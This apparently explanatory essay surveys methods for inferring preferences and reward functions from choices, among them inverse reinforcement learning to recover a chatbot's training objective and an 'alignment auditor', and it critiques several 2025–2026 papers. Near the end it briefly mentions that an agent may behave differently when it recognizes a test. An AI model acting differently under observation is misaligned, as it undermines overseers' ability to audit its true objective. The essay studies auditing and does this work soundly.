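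Differences between groups matter even to a developer who wants a single chatbot. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A by 1 unit and 30 percent prefer B by 5, with the same noise scale for everyone. Then A wins 51 percent of comparisons, although B's average reward is 0.8 higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of estimators, covering most practical methods, can't recover even the variance of preferences from anonymous choices. Knowing which pairs of choices came from the same person is enough to estimate the variance.

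### Adding signals of preference strength

Repeated choices can show how strong a preference is, but large datasets usually contain each comparison only once. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds other evidence of strength, such as how quickly a person chose, whether they called the preference clear or slight, or how many annotators agreed.

Some people simply read faster than others, so the method can rank comparisons by strength within a group, such as one annotator's answers. Suppose the preferred answers in two comparisons lead by $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the first preference seems stronger. The model gives this order the probability

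$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}.$$

The 1s represent an artificial item with a score of 0 that always ranks last, which pushes both leads to be positive. When the group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

In simulations with response times, the method matched the ordinary model's performance with 61 to 83 percent of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgements per pair. Using agreement as the signal raised the score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points, and matched the ordinary model with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Stated strength added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response times did poorly, perhaps because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices.

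Measuring agreement between four people is much like asking the same question four times, so the gain may come mostly from better estimates of the choice probabilities. Agreement can also mislead when the population is divided, because strong preferences on both sides look like one weak preference. None of these signals determines $c(x)$, because they all concern differences between answers to the same prompt.

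### Inferring a language model's objective from its outputs

Can an outsider recover the reward that a company used to train a chatbot? Researchers usually treat each prompt as a one-off choice among possible answers and compare the trained model with the starting model. If training reached its optimum, rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

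The last term depends only on the prompt. If training raised one answer's probability from 1 to 4 percent and cut another's from 2 to 1 percent, the first answer's reward is higher than the second's by β ln 8, or about 2.08β.

This is the log-probability reward from the two rooms, measured relative to the starting model. It is more informative here because we know roughly how training turned the reward into behaviour. But it covers only what training changed, since any tendency the starting model already had cancels out.

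In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tested IRL on small language models of 135 to 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to be less toxic, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true training reward. For each toxic prompt, they paired an output from the original model with one from the trained model, and assumed that the trained model's output was better. This gave 20,000 pairs for each type of model.

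Failure-aware IRL gives extra weight to "failures", pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second component of the reward learns only from these pairs and has to separate them more sharply. One version finds failures from the score gaps alone, and the other also uses toxicity labels. The table shows the results for one model, Pythia-410M. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward classifies outputs, and higher is better. The last column shows the distance between the inferred and true scores after removing differences in level and scale. A distance of 0 means perfect agreement, and two unrelated lists of normally distributed scores would be about 1.4 apart.

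| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| With failures from score gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| With failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| With failures from score gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| With failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The version with the best classification scores is further from the true reward than either standard method, although the paper's text calls it the closest. A reward can accurately separate toxic text from harmless text and still be wrong about how much worse one output is than another. The versions closest to the true reward needed labels, which an outsider investigating an unknown objective wouldn't have.

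Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter requirements on failures shrink the set of compatible rewards, and conclude that this can't increase the distance from the true reward. That doesn't follow, because the smaller set may exclude the true reward. The trained model sometimes produces the more toxic output of a pair by chance, and the stricter requirements then push the method even more strongly toward rating that output as better.

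As a further test, they retrained the original model with the inferred rewards. About 6 percent of its outputs were toxic with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9 percent with standard IRL and 4 percent with the true reward. So the inferred reward is useful for reducing toxicity. But a reward that only penalized swear words might also do well on this test, and we would need prompts that invite polite insults to tell the two rewards apart.

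*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, reports a distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. It updates the distribution over several rounds of data and treats its shrinking width as evidence that the ambiguity is decreasing. This is risky because the paper's approximation treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always change together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the data determine the sum to within 0.1, the correct standard deviation for each weight is about 0.71. The approximation would give 0.10, and this figure would keep falling with more data. The paper's check for unfamiliar prompts, where the inferred reward is less certain, could have the same weakness.

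Newer work uses larger models and more varied objectives. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B with each of five known reward models, then inferred the rewards by learning to distinguish the trained model's answer from several answers by the original model. The inferred rewards ordered 84 to 88 percent of pairs correctly and had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred answers from new models trained with the inferred rewards 46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

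Beigi and colleagues try to infer a reward that explains the change in behaviour, which need not be the exact one used in training. They then split the inferred reward into features to find those that reward bad habits, such as padding.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Even an analyst who knew an AI's objective might not be able to predict what it would do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make assumptions that favour the analyst. They assume that the AI acts as though it has a model of cause and effect and chooses the best action according to that model. They also assume that the AI is right about the effects of its actions in the training environment, and that the analyst can observe both those effects and the AI's reward. But the analyst doesn't know what the AI believes would happen under other conditions.

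In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. After training, every patient takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

Training gave no data on how the other 60 percent would respond with good blood pressure, so the AI could believe that anywhere from none to all of them would recover. It could expect treatment 1 to work for 40 to 100 percent of all patients and treatment 0 for 20 to 80 percent. The advantage of treatment 1 is between −40 and 80 percentage points, so we can't rule out either choice. With the same recovery rates, we could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had good blood pressure, because its best case would then be worse than treatment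 1's worst case.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows only that something has changed, but not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Observing it in several environments can narrow the range. The range widens under weaker assumptions. If the AI pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90 percent of the time when the observed measure is good, the range becomes −0.64 to 0.82. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, it becomes −1 to 1.

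### Which remedies carry over

It is much easier to vary conditions for AI systems than for people. A developer can give a model the same prompt thousands of times, change one detail, and start again without the model remembering. For an agent that uses tools, the developer can also change what each action leads to, such as by locking the door between the two rooms. Comparing the agent's choices across settings still assumes that its objective stays the same, which may not hold if it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. More prompts also won't determine $c(x)$, since the model never chooses which prompt it gets.

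Another useful check is to test a recovery method on models trained on known objectives, which has no good equivalent for people. This shows whether the method can recover a reward under favourable conditions. It doesn't show that a model pursues the reward it was trained on, because a related objective might have produced the same behaviour in training. The check is most informative if the test prompts include cases where the likely alternative objectives would lead to different behaviour.

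Using randomness to measure the strength of preferences is harder to justify. Developers use a number called the temperature to control how random a model's outputs are. If a model picks one of two single-token answers 73 percent of the time, halving the temperature raises this to 88 percent without changing the model's objective.

It is also hard to find an answer whose reward is known for every prompt. A refusal, for example, probably deserves a different reward when the prompt asks how to build a bomb than when it asks how to bake bread.
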